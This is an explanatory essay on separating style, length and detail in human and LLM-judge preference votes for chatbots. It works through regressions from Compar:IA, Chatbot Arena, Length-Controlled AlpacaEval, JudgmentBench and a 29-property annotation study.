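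Suppose that bold and headers each add 0.1 to the log-odds per standard deviation, and that their correlation is 0.8. An answer that is one standard deviation ahead on bold will then be, on average, 0.8 standard deviations ahead on headers, so a regression with bold alone will give bold a coefficient of about 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. A regression with headers alone will also give headers about 0.18. The two add up to 0.36, although an answer that is one standard deviation ahead on both gains only 0.2. A regression with both features gives the correct 0.1 for each, but the intervals are about 1.7 times as wide because only 36% of the variation in each feature is independent of the other.

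The French estimates show the same double counting. Multiplying the separate estimates for bold, headers and lists would imply that an answer one standard deviation ahead on all three has 81% higher odds of winning. In the regression with all the formatting features, the increase is 38%.

Adding the other features cuts the coefficient for bold by nearly half but barely changes the regression's accuracy. With formatting alone, the regression classifies 63.5% of the votes correctly. Adding length raises this to 63.7%, and adding the language measures raises it to 64.2%.

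Dropping one of the overlapping features usually makes the remaining coefficients more precise, but it also changes what they mean. In the invented example, dropping headers gives bold a precise coefficient of 0.18, which describes bold together with the headers that tend to accompany it. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* states in its subtitle that omitting variables "is not the solution", and notes that strong correlation makes coefficients sensitive to small changes in the data.

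The two rounds of voting in *RSI Arena*, with only 795 and 1,096 votes, provide an example of that sensitivity:

| Feature | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.223 | −0.007 |
| Sum | 0.679 | 0.726 |

Taken alone, the first round suggests that voters like bold text and don't care about headers, while the second suggests the reverse. Yet the four coefficients have similar sums in both rounds, so an answer that was one unit ahead on all four features had about twice the odds of winning in each. The match may be partly luck, since the intervals are wide and the chatbots changed between rounds. But we should expect it when features are correlated, because their combined association can be estimated much more precisely than each feature's share of it. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling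 and multi-model inference in ecology* points out that the coefficients of positively correlated variables can be negatively correlated, so if one comes out too high, the other tends to come out too low.

### The effect of chatbot scores

Zilinskas and colleagues also fitted their full regression without a score for each chatbot. The estimates were much larger:

| Feature | Without chatbot scores | With chatbot scores |
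|---|---|---|
| Bold | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Vocabulary variety | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Mean sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

The effect of the scores is clearest for sentence length. Chatbots that usually write long sentences win more often, but writing longer sentences than usual in a particular answer seems to make little difference. The higher win rate probably comes mostly from other differences between chatbots, such as how good or how recent they are.

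The 18-point drop for bold may not be due entirely to quality, because the scores also absorb the effect of any style that a chatbot uses consistently. The scores do not adjust for anything that varies from answer to answer, which Zilinskas and colleagues say could include correctness, refusals and the difficulty of the prompt.

### Vocabulary variety and its two measures

The largest positive estimate in the full regression is for variety of vocabulary. The simplest measure of variety is the type–token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words are repeated. If the first 100 words of an answer include 70 different ones, its ratio is 0.70. If the next 100 words also include 70 different ones, but 30 of those have already appeared, the ratio for the whole answer is 110/200, or 0.55.

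The moving-average type–token ratio, or MATTR, avoids this by always measuring passages of the same length. Zilinskas and colleagues calculate the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on, then average the results. In the French data, MATTR has a rank correlation of only 0.05 with length, so its estimate should change little when length, lists and bold are also included. *Measurement of Lexical Diversity in Children’s Spoken Language* cautions that MATTR scores change with window size, which makes them hard to compare between studies, but Zilinskas and colleagues report that their result does not depend on using a 50-word window.

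The same regression includes the raw ratio, with an estimate of −26.3%. This is better read as another reflection of length than as evidence that voters dislike varied vocabulary, since longer answers usually have lower raw ratios and MATTR, which also measures variety, has an estimate of +16.8%. Length itself has an estimate of only +8.3%, but an answer that is one standard deviation longer and one standard deviation lower in raw ratio has about 47% higher odds of winning, other things equal. The 8.3% alone therefore badly understates how strongly length is associated with winning.

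Zilinskas and colleagues also tried other ways of measuring vocabulary. The estimate was +12.7% with MTLD, another length-resistant measure, +11.7% when they left out function words (such as "the" and "of" in English), and +13.3% when they left out capitalised words to exclude most names. Vocabulary's association with winning is 16.5% among longer answers but only 4.5% among shorter ones. Length shows the opposite pattern, with an association of 6.3% among longer answers and 44.6% among shorter ones.

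A stable estimate for MATTR does not show that it causes votes, because the estimate can still reflect an unmeasured confounder. A specific, knowledgeable answer tends to use more technical terms, and an answer that repeats itself uses fewer different words. Voters could be reacting to the knowledge or the repetition, and adding bold text or length to the regression would not show whether they were.

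### Single-turn and multi-turn conversations

In 88.7% of the contests, the user had sent one message before voting. In the others, the user had sent at least two. Zilinskas and colleagues let each formatting coefficient differ between these groups, first with formatting features only:

| Feature | One user message | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
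| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

In the full regression, the estimate for bold still falls sharply, from 15.8% to 3.1%. The estimate for MATTR falls from 16.2% to 13.7%, which is not a significant change.

Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that bold text makes an answer's structure visible at a glance, and that this may matter less once a voter has seen how each chatbot follows instructions and responds to corrections. They cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from instructional material. They acknowledge that the meta-analysis doesn't predict the difference they found. It tested whether such cues help less when learners already know the subject, and found no sign of this.

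The comparison is descriptive because users decide whether to continue. People may stop after one message when one answer is obviously better laid out, and continue when the two answers look equally good. Bold would then be more weakly associated with votes in the longer conversations even if continuing changed nobody's mind. The prompts may also differ between one-message and longer conversations. Letting the formatting coefficients vary by subject leaves the pattern almost unchanged, but a subject label such as "education" covers many kinds of request.

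The way Zilinskas and colleagues measure formatting could also contribute, because they total it over all of a chatbot's messages up to the vote. Ten extra bold passages are much easier to notice in one answer than spread over four. This can't be the whole explanation, since length also accumulates over a conversation and its estimate changes much less, from 10.9% to 7.7%. To find out whether longer conversations weaken the effect of bold, researchers would need to add and remove it at random in both short and long conversations.

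### Differences between tasks

The pooled estimate for code blocks in the formatting-only regression is +0.8%, with an interval from −0.8% to +4.5%, so it does not show a clear preference for or against them. Zilinskas and colleagues then sorted the opening prompts by type of task and fitted the regression within each type. An asterisk marks an interval that excludes zero.

| Task | Votes | Code blocks | Bold |
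|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | −1.0% | +26.7%* |
| Writing | 12,587 | −6.1%* | +15.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +13.1%* | +28.1%* |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +6.4% | +19.1%* |
| List or table | 2,956 | +16.8%* | +7.8% |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | −4.5% | +34.7%* |
| Advice | 2,618 | −1.5% | +38.9%* |
| Translation | 2,451 | +23.2%* | −11.8% |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +10.3% | +16.3% |

Code blocks are associated with winning when the user asks for code, a table or a translation, and with losing when the user asks for a piece of writing. The estimate is close to zero for explanations, which account for far more votes than any other type. The pooled estimate therefore averages positive and negative associations, weighted towards tasks where code blocks have little use.

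This classification is rough because it relies on French keywords that nobody has checked against human labels, and about a third of the prompts fall into an "other" category that the table leaves out. Zilinskas and colleagues did not correct the intervals for multiple testing. Across the five formatting features and nine tasks, 17 of the 45 intervals exclude zero, when chance alone would produce about two. Most of these associations are therefore probably real, but any single one could be due to chance. The contrast between code and writing is among the firmer results because the two estimates have opposite signs and both intervals exclude zero.

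The estimate for bold is more consistent. It is positive in eight of the nine tasks and in all 14 subjects that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed separately, ranging from 15.0% for education to 63.7% for politics and government.

### Bias or a sign of quality?

As with Arena's adjustment, adjusting for formatting here may remove a bias, or it may remove credit for the clearer structure of better answers. Zilinskas and colleagues could not determine how much each explanation contributes, and the site's operators likewise write in *compar:IA* that stylistic bias is difficult to separate from genuine preference.

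Several further analyses do not settle whether formatting itself wins votes or good chatbots happen to format more. Chatbots that format more have higher unadjusted ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but either explanation could produce this. After the adjustment, the correlation is still 0.46. The correlation of −0.98 between the chatbots' rating changes and how much they format only confirms that the adjustment penalises heavy formatters, as it must. Bold also has a larger association with votes among low-rated chatbots (20.3%) than among high-rated ones (13.5%). Perhaps presentation matters more when the content is weak, but the ratings that define these groups come from the same votes.

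Adjusting for all the measured features moves 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b falls by 48 places and GPT-5.3 rises by 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard now adjusts for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, switching this adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but they would be judging it by other rankings and the chatbots' reputations. The adjusted order also has surprising results, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash still ranking ahead of the newer and more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compar:IA's operators do not claim that the ranking measures ability. Their *From votes to a leaderboard* describes it as a record of users' subjective preferences, not of the answers' accuracy.

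### Do adjusted rankings agree better with benchmarks?

If presentation were only a bias, removing it might bring the ranking closer to tests that don't depend on people's votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the French ranking with seven such benchmarks, using the same chatbots for each version. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability broadly, and the others test particular skills such as science, mathematics and programming. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings put the chatbots in the same order.

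| Benchmark | Chatbots | Unadjusted | Formatting only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

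Adjusting for formatting lowers the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and adjusting for everything lowers it with six. But every interval for these changes includes zero, and the seven results are not independent because they use the same French ranking and many of the same chatbots. The adjusted ranking may therefore be slightly worse, equally good or slightly better at tracking capability.

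The comparison makes it unlikely that adjusting for formatting brings the French ranking much closer to general capability. The ranking's correlation with the Epoch index barely changed, and the interval for the adjustment's effect runs from −0.079 to +0.054.

Correlation with a benchmark cannot show whether formatting is a bias. Suppose that bold text sways voters for no good reason, but that more capable chatbots also use more of it. The bias then helps capable chatbots, so correctly removing it could lower the correlation. Benchmarks also don't measure everything that makes an answer good. Someone who asks for advice may reasonably prefer a clear answer from a chatbot that is mediocre at mathematics. In *RSI Arena*, human ratings of the chatbots had a rank correlation of 0.95 with WildBench, a test of chat answers, but did not track performance in competition mathematics.

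The French ranking agrees slightly better with rankings from Arena's votes after the formatting adjustment. The estimated increases range from 0.008 to 0.072, but their intervals also include zero. Like Compar:IA, Arena ranks chatbots by people's preferences, so closer agreement with it would not show that the adjusted ranking reflected capability better.

GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, the chatbots with the most striking changes, are also missing from the main comparison. Zilinskas and colleagues matched only identical versions of a chatbot, and neither had a match in the Epoch index. The index therefore provides no evidence about whether GPT-5.3 should rank 47th or first.

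## Length and detail: three attempts to separate them

Length had the largest coefficient in Chatbot Arena's regression, but neither that regression nor the French one includes a measure of detail. The length coefficient may therefore partly reflect detail, as it did in the invented dataset. If voters liked detail but disliked reading long answers, a length coefficient could be near zero even though both properties mattered to them. Tastes also vary, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) detected at least one request for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and at least one for shorter answers from 7%.

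It is hard to tell from ordinary votes whether people prefer length or detail, because few answers are long and empty or short and detailed. Researchers have tried to separate the two by predicting votes at equal length, by writing texts of equal length with different amounts of information, and by regenerating the weaker of two answers so that it is the longer one.

### Confounder or mediator?

Researchers disagree about whether to call length a confounder or a mediator. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) calls it a confounding factor, and *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a paper about reward models, draws it as a confounder in its causal diagram. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues treat it as a mediator, though they also use the word "confounder" in places.

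Both labels can be right, because the role of length depends on which effect we want to estimate and on what the writer decided first. In the invented dataset, the content came first and the length followed from it. But a writer can start with a target of 600 words and then look for material to fill them.

| Effect on the vote | What the writer decides first | Role of the other property |
|---|---|---|
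| Effect of detail | The content | Length is a mediator |
| Effect of detail | The length | Length is a confounder |
| Effect of length | The content | Detail is a confounder |
| Effect of length | The length | Detail is a mediator |

The votes look the same whether the content or the length came first, so a regression cannot identify which role length played. A real dataset probably contains both cases.

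### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that uses a language model in place of human voters. The chatbot under test and a baseline chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, and for each instruction it gives the probability that it prefers the tested chatbot's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

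The judge strongly favoured long answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline chatbot to answer in as much detail as possible, its answers beat its normal ones 64.3% of the time, compared with 22.9% when they asked it to be concise. Automatic judges still favour long answers. In a medical test in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher among answers to the same question.

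To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fit a generalised linear model, the family of regressions to which logistic regression belongs. For a tested chatbot $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it is

$$\log\frac{P(m\text{ wins})}{P(b\text{ wins})}=\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\sigma}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}.$$

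The model term plays the same role as the difference in scores in the Bradley–Terry model. In the length term, $\ell_m-\ell_b$ is the difference in length and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so a lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, a lead of two counts as 0.96, and larger leads never count as more than 1. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the $\psi$s let difficulty affect some chatbots more than others. Dubois and colleagues include this term mainly to make the estimates more precise.

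Length-Controlled AlpacaEval estimates the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the chatbots together, and then fits the other parameters separately for each chatbot so that adding a new one doesn't change the old scores. Each chatbot therefore has its own length coefficient $\phi$, whereas Chatbot Arena uses one coefficient for all of them.

The last step is to set the length difference to zero, which deletes the length term, and to average the predicted probabilities over the instructions:

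$$\text{length-controlled win rate}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x)}}\right].$$

Suppose a chatbot is exactly as good as the baseline on every instruction, has a $\phi$ of 0.8, and writes responses one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. It wins 64.8% of the comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already done much the same with human judges, using the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths and setting it to zero, which represents equal lengths. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) also predicted human votes at equal length, but cautioned that the method works only if the regression has accurately learned how length relates to preference.

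Separating the effects of length and detail is hard when a chatbot's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, which is another case of poor overlap. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for poor overlap, and suggests that this may have distorted the score of a model whose answers had grown by an average of 1,883 characters.

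The correction can also go wrong when short and long answers differ in other ways. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers were terrible, and the regression attributed their failure to their length. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, compared with an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. Adding a penalty on large values of $\phi$ lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

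### What "the same length" means

Dubois and colleagues want to know how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. As on Chatbot Arena, the chatbot determines how long its answers are, so they treat length as a mediator and want only the part of the chatbot's effect that does not pass through length. Epidemiologists call this a controlled direct effect, which *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* defines as the average change in the outcome if we changed the exposure (here, the chatbot) while setting the mediator (length) to a fixed level.

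As with Arena's adjustment, unmeasured detail can bias the estimate, because correcting for length may also remove credit for useful material. The instruction term helps only a little, since it measures the instruction's difficulty, not the answer's content.

The regression also produces no actual answer of the new length, and it doesn't specify how a writer would shorten or lengthen one. The length at which the two answers match might matter too. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that a controlled direct effect differs across levels of the mediator when the exposure and mediator interact. One chatbot could be better than another at 100 words and worse at 600, but the regression includes only the difference in length, so it predicts the same result at both lengths.

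The length-controlled score is much less sensitive to instructions about length. The baseline chatbot's score now varies only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when verbose, though Claude 2.1's still varies from 18.2% to 30.3%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise moved one model's score between 23% and 29% by changing its target length. But I would not expect a good measure to be perfectly stable, because a chatbot that tries to be brief leaves things out, and some of them may have been worth including.

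### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence for the correction is that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covers 38 chatbots, and the bootstrap p-value for the increase is 0.07, so chance could explain it. An increase is plausible, though, because an old version of GPT-4 whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's rose 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell. Developers of open models may have been tuning them to score well with AlpacaEval's judge.

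For someone who wants a cheap substitute for Arena's ranking, the higher correlation is what matters, but it is much weaker evidence that the correction isolates the effect of length. The Arena ranking of early 2024 had no style control, so it included whatever preference for long answers the human voters had. If people rewarded length for its own sake, a score that completely removed the effect of length should have agreed with Arena less well, other things equal. The improvement suggests that the automatic judge favored length more than people did, and that the correction removed some of the excess. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" and expect it to have biases of its own. A ranking of chatbots also can't show whether the correction is right for any particular pair of texts.

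### Matching the length of the reference answer

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared these scores with human votes. They had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions under three prompts, which asked for concise answers, detailed answers, or answers that combined detail, relevance and logic. Then 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry compared GPT-4's answers with reference answers. One version of the comparison used AlpacaEval's usual references, which average 364 words, and the other used GPT-4 answers from the same 200-word band as the answers being tested.

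| GPT-4's answers | People, usual reference | Length-controlled score | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled score with the votes against the usual reference, find large gaps, and conclude that the score has inherent problems. This criticism seems unfair, because a prediction for answers of equal length should differ from votes on answers of unequal length. The votes against a reference of similar length are a better test, and the score differs from them by 6, 2 and 10 points.

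The length correction did worse on concise answers from two other models. Against references of similar length, people chose Llama 3 70B's concise answers 7.2% of the time and Qwen 1.5 72B's 8.6% of the time, while the length-controlled scores were 25.7% and 31.0%. The correction probably raised the scores of short answers too much. Some of the gap may come from the wide length bands, which count a 40-word answer and a 190-word answer as a match.

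Hu and colleagues also propose that long answers win votes because they contain more information. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy and which grows with length.

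Their best evidence comes from pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The automatic judge preferred the single copy, so extra words alone are not enough to win. But repetition looks like a malfunction, and a judge could penalize it while still favoring length in normal prose.

In the rest of their data, information and length rise together, so their effects cannot be separated. As GPT-4's average answer grew from 146 words to 913, its average entropy rose from 0.51 to 0.63. The judge's preference for GPT-4's answers also rose, from 20.7% to 71.2% at 708 words, before slipping to 67.0% for the longest answers. The same problem affects the human votes. A reference answer of 500 words contains more detail than one of 150, so matching the length also matches much of the detail. The fall in the detailed answers' win rate from 61.6% to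 56.0% may therefore reflect the loss of their advantage in content as well as in length.

### Image descriptions of equal length

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, avoided this by controlling the content themselves. They used photographs from COCO, a public collection in which each photograph has five captions by different people. GPT-4o-mini turned one caption into a verbose description, which gave the same information in more words, and combined all five into a composite description. One original caption mentions three girls playing a video game together. The verbose version describes them as "engaged in the activity of playing", while the composite adds that they are young, sitting next to each other and using a Nintendo Wii with wheels.

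Kapur and colleagues then selected verbose and composite descriptions of matching length. They recruited 30 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person saw 30 photographs, each with two descriptions, and chose the description they would rather receive if they couldn't see the image. This produced 900 choices across several kinds of pair.

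The analysis was a logistic regression of the choice on the type of description and its length. Verbose descriptions had a coefficient of −1.40 relative to composite ones (z = −4.6, p < 0.001), so their odds of being chosen were about a quarter as high. If each description has its own row in the regression, as the formula suggests, the composite would win about two contests in three.

Composite descriptions also did better than the original captions, with a coefficient of 1.85 (z = 2.54, p = 0.01). Those two types differ in length as well as content, so this estimate relies on the regression to remove the effect of length. It is also far less precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 3.3, so the odds could be 1.5 to 27 times as high.

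The matched comparison is good evidence that people can prefer the more detailed description when both are similar in length. In a second study, Kapur and colleagues asked which description was more specific, and participants again chose the composite over the verbose one. Descriptions that participants judged more specific in the second study also tended to win in the first.

The verbose descriptions are also badly written, so people may have rejected them for their stilted padding rather than their lack of information. Kapur and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have left such artefacts. They added word frequency and a readability score to the regression, and neither predicted the choices, but both are crude measures of style.

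The sample was enough to establish an average preference, but not to compare individuals. The regression treats one person's 30 choices as if 30 people had made them, so the p-values are probably too small. Choosing a caption for a photograph is also quite different from choosing between two chatbots' answers to a question.

The instructions matter more. Because annotators often use length as a shortcut, Kapur and colleagues warned participants that some long descriptions contain less information than shorter ones, and asked them to take this into account. The warning makes sense for a study of whether people value specificity, but it means the experiment cannot measure how much length sways voters who haven't been warned. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) went further and asked judges to treat each summary's length as its budget and pick the summary that used its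 budget better. With this instruction, length had no significant effect on quality.

Kapur and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini shorten its own image descriptions, either by asking it to be as concise as possible or by setting a limit of 200 characters. They scored specificity by checking how well a program could use each description to pick out its photograph from 5,000. At the same length, descriptions written under the character limit were less specific than the concise ones. This matters for AlpacaEval's imaginary answers of equal length, because "the same answer, but shorter" can refer to texts with quite different amounts of information.

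### JudgmentBench: making the weaker answer longer

Kapur and colleagues varied detail at a fixed length. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, did something closer to the reverse with legal documents. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 30 legal tasks under prompts that set six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness, to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". In 1,530 comparisons between documents of different levels, practising lawyers chose the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time.

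The higher-quality document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, all but about 11. An excellent document was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. A regression cannot separate quality from length with so few exceptions.

The size of the gap in length did not help much either. The lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was at most 337 words, 70.7% when it was between 596 and 961, and 65.7% when it was more than 961. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may respond to which document is longer, not to how much longer it is. But lawyers who ignored length could have produced the same pattern.

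Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, with a target of

$$T=2w_E-w_B$$

words, where $w_E$ and $w_B$ are the original lengths of the excellent and weaker documents. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 900, the target was 2,100, so the gap was still 600 words but in the other direction. They accepted the first complete version that came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent document. Twelve of the original lawyers then returned and judged 300 of these pairs, each of which they had seen before with the shorter version.

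| | Excellent vs intermediate | Excellent vs good | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Excellent document's win rate before | 74.4% | 64.2% | 70.3% |
| Excellent document's win rate after | 42.8% | 45.0% | 43.7% |
| Drop, in points | 31.7 | 19.2 | 26.7 |

The excellent documents had not changed, but they went from winning most contests to losing most of them. Only 12 lawyers took part, so the 95% interval for the overall drop is wide, from 11.3 to 41.1 points, but even a drop of 11.3 points is substantial.

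To divide the original advantage into parts, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it. Let $L$ be the part associated with length and $Q$ the remainder. Then

$$p_{\text{before}}=0.5+Q+L,\qquad p_{\text{after}}=0.5+Q-L.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving the result gives $L$ = (70.3 − 43.7)/2, or 13.3 points. Averaging the two win rates and subtracting 50 gives $Q$ = 7.0 points. About 66% of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point lead is therefore associated with length. The remaining 34% has an interval from 5.8% to 56.5%.

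Yang and colleagues say this does not prove that two thirds of the lawyers' preference was a bias towards length, because a new version with hundreds of extra words may also contain more useful analysis. The prompt still told Claude to be concise and not to pad, so it is unlikely that all the extra words were filler. In legal work, covering an additional exception or risk can make a document better. Writing a new version and selecting it for its length may also have changed its quality in other ways.

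A small extension of their model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the new versions were better in substance, and that this cost the excellent documents a further $d$ points:

$$p_{\text{after}}=0.5+Q-L-d.$$

The original formula then overstates $L$ by $d/2$ and understates $Q$ by the same amount. If $d$ were 10 points, the true values would be 8.3 for length and 12.0 for the rest, so length would account for less than half of the lead. If $d$ were 26.7 points, length would have had no effect. The formula could also understate $L$. If the pressure to reach a word count made the new versions 10 points worse, the true values would be 18.3 for length and 2.0 for the rest.

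Yang and colleagues could measure the effect of rewriting alone by having Claude rewrite the weaker documents at their original length and asking lawyers to judge those too. To separate the effect of extra words from that of extra analysis, they would also need long versions that add nothing new, like Kapur and colleagues' verbose descriptions but better written.

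## Twenty-nine properties labelled by a language model

A program can count words and bold passages, but it can't judge how informative, polite or accurate an answer is. For such properties, researchers can use LLM annotation, in which a language model labels answers in place of human readers. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used it to label nearly all of the 29 properties they had listed in advance, then regressed votes from Chatbot Arena on the properties. Some later methods search for properties without a preset list.

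The votes come from conversations that the Arena team released in 2023. Li and colleagues dropped ties and conversations with more than one turn. They suspected that people want different things from different kinds of request, so they balanced the sample. They took 400 pairs with unsafe prompts and sorted the rest into ten scenarios, such as code, advice and creative writing. They then drew 820 pairs from each of the two most common scenarios and 400 from each of the others, for a total of 5,240 pairs. Balancing makes scenarios easier to compare, but averages over this sample don't represent Arena's ordinary traffic.

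### How GPT-4-Turbo labelled the answers

Twenty-one of the properties are basic ones, such as whether an answer is friendly, clear or well formatted. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, rated each answer on these properties from 0 (no match) to 3 (a perfect match). Both answers were in a single prompt so that the model would rate them by the same standard. Li and colleagues left the user's question out of the prompt except when rating relevance and novelty, because including it disturbed the other ratings. They measured length by counting words.

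Five more properties apply only to some prompts. An answer can't support the user's stance, for example, if the user hasn't expressed one. GPT-4-Turbo therefore labelled these properties in two rounds, first listing any constraints, stances and mistakes in the prompt, and then judging how each answer dealt with each item. It found explicit constraints in 1,418 prompts, but subjective stances in only 388 and expressions of feeling in 121.

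The last three properties are the absence of minor, moderate and severe errors. Li and colleagues first prompted GPT-4-Turbo to assess whether it could check the answers reliably, and excluded the cases where its output was no. For the remaining cases, they used it to list factual mistakes, contradictions of the prompt, wrong arithmetic and faulty code, giving it a reference answer that it had also generated.

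### From ratings to +1, 0 or −1

Li and colleagues then reduced each property to one of three values: +1 if answer A did better, −1 if B did better and 0 if they tied. Two answers count as different in length only if the shorter one has less than 70% as many words as the longer one. They count as different in relevance only if one is completely irrelevant and the other is not.

One of their examples is a request for a day's itinerary in Paris, with vegan meals and no museums. The user preferred answer A.

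| Property | Answer A | Answer B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 102 | 346 | −1 |
| Rich information | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Clear | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Relevant | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Satisfies constraints | 3.0 | 2.2 | +1 |
| Supports stances | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Severe errors | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Moderate errors | 1 | 4 | +1 |

The three values don't record the size of each difference, so a one-point lead in clarity counts as much as a three-point lead. In the example, GPT-4-Turbo also marked Answer B down three times for including a museum, which it counted as breaking a constraint, opposing the user's stance and making a moderate error. The regression then has to divide the credit for avoiding one fault among three properties.

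### The regression and its prior

Write $\phi_i$ for the value of property $i$ and $\alpha_i$ for its weight. The model is

$$P(A \text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i}}.$$

This regression is the same as in the earlier sections but omits the chatbots' scores, so the coefficient for a property that good chatbots tend to have can partly reflect their other strengths. The error labels should account for some of the difference in quality, but probably not all of it.

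Li and colleagues fitted the model separately for each scenario. With as few as 400 votes for up to 29 weights, an ordinary regression would give erratic results, so they used a Bayesian one, which starts from a prior belief about the weights and updates it with the votes. Their prior is a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.1:

$$p(\alpha_i)\propto e^{-|\alpha_i|/0.1}.$$

The distribution is centred on zero, with 95% of its probability between −0.3 and 0.3. Its scale was chosen by checking predictions on held-out votes.

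A prior this narrow has a large effect in a small sample. Suppose a property differs in half of 400 pairs and an ordinary regression would give it a weight of 0.5. The prior reduces that weight to about 0.3. If the property differs in only 40 of the pairs, even a weight of 1 shrinks to about 0.2. A result close to neutral can therefore mean either that voters didn't care about the property or that the answers seldom differed in it. The second explanation is likely for humour, which had an average rating of 0.08 out of 3.

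The prior also affects how credit is divided between correlated properties. If two properties always have the same value, the votes determine only the sum of their weights. Suppose the sum is 0.4. An ordinary regression could easily split it into 2.4 and −2.0. Under the prior, such a split is very improbable, but 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, and every other split without a negative weight are equally probable. Li and colleagues report the average over all plausible weights, so each property would get 0.2. The lasso, a common method that applies the same penalty but keeps only the single best set of weights, might give one property 0.4 and the other nothing. Neither result would be evidence about which property voters liked.

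Li and colleagues convert each weight $\alpha_i$ to a "degree of preference", $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_i})$, to make it easier to interpret. This is the model's probability that an answer wins if it does better on property $i$ and the two answers are equal on every other property. A weight of zero gives a probability of 50%.

### Are people less sensitive to errors?

Li and colleagues also asked 32 language models to choose between the same pairs of answers, and fitted the regression to each model's choices. The table gives the average degree of preference for an answer with fewer errors:

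| Kind of error | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.86% | 76.19% | 65.27% |
| Moderate | 52.45% | 58.00% | 55.67% |
| Minor | 49.01% | 50.11% | 50.54% |

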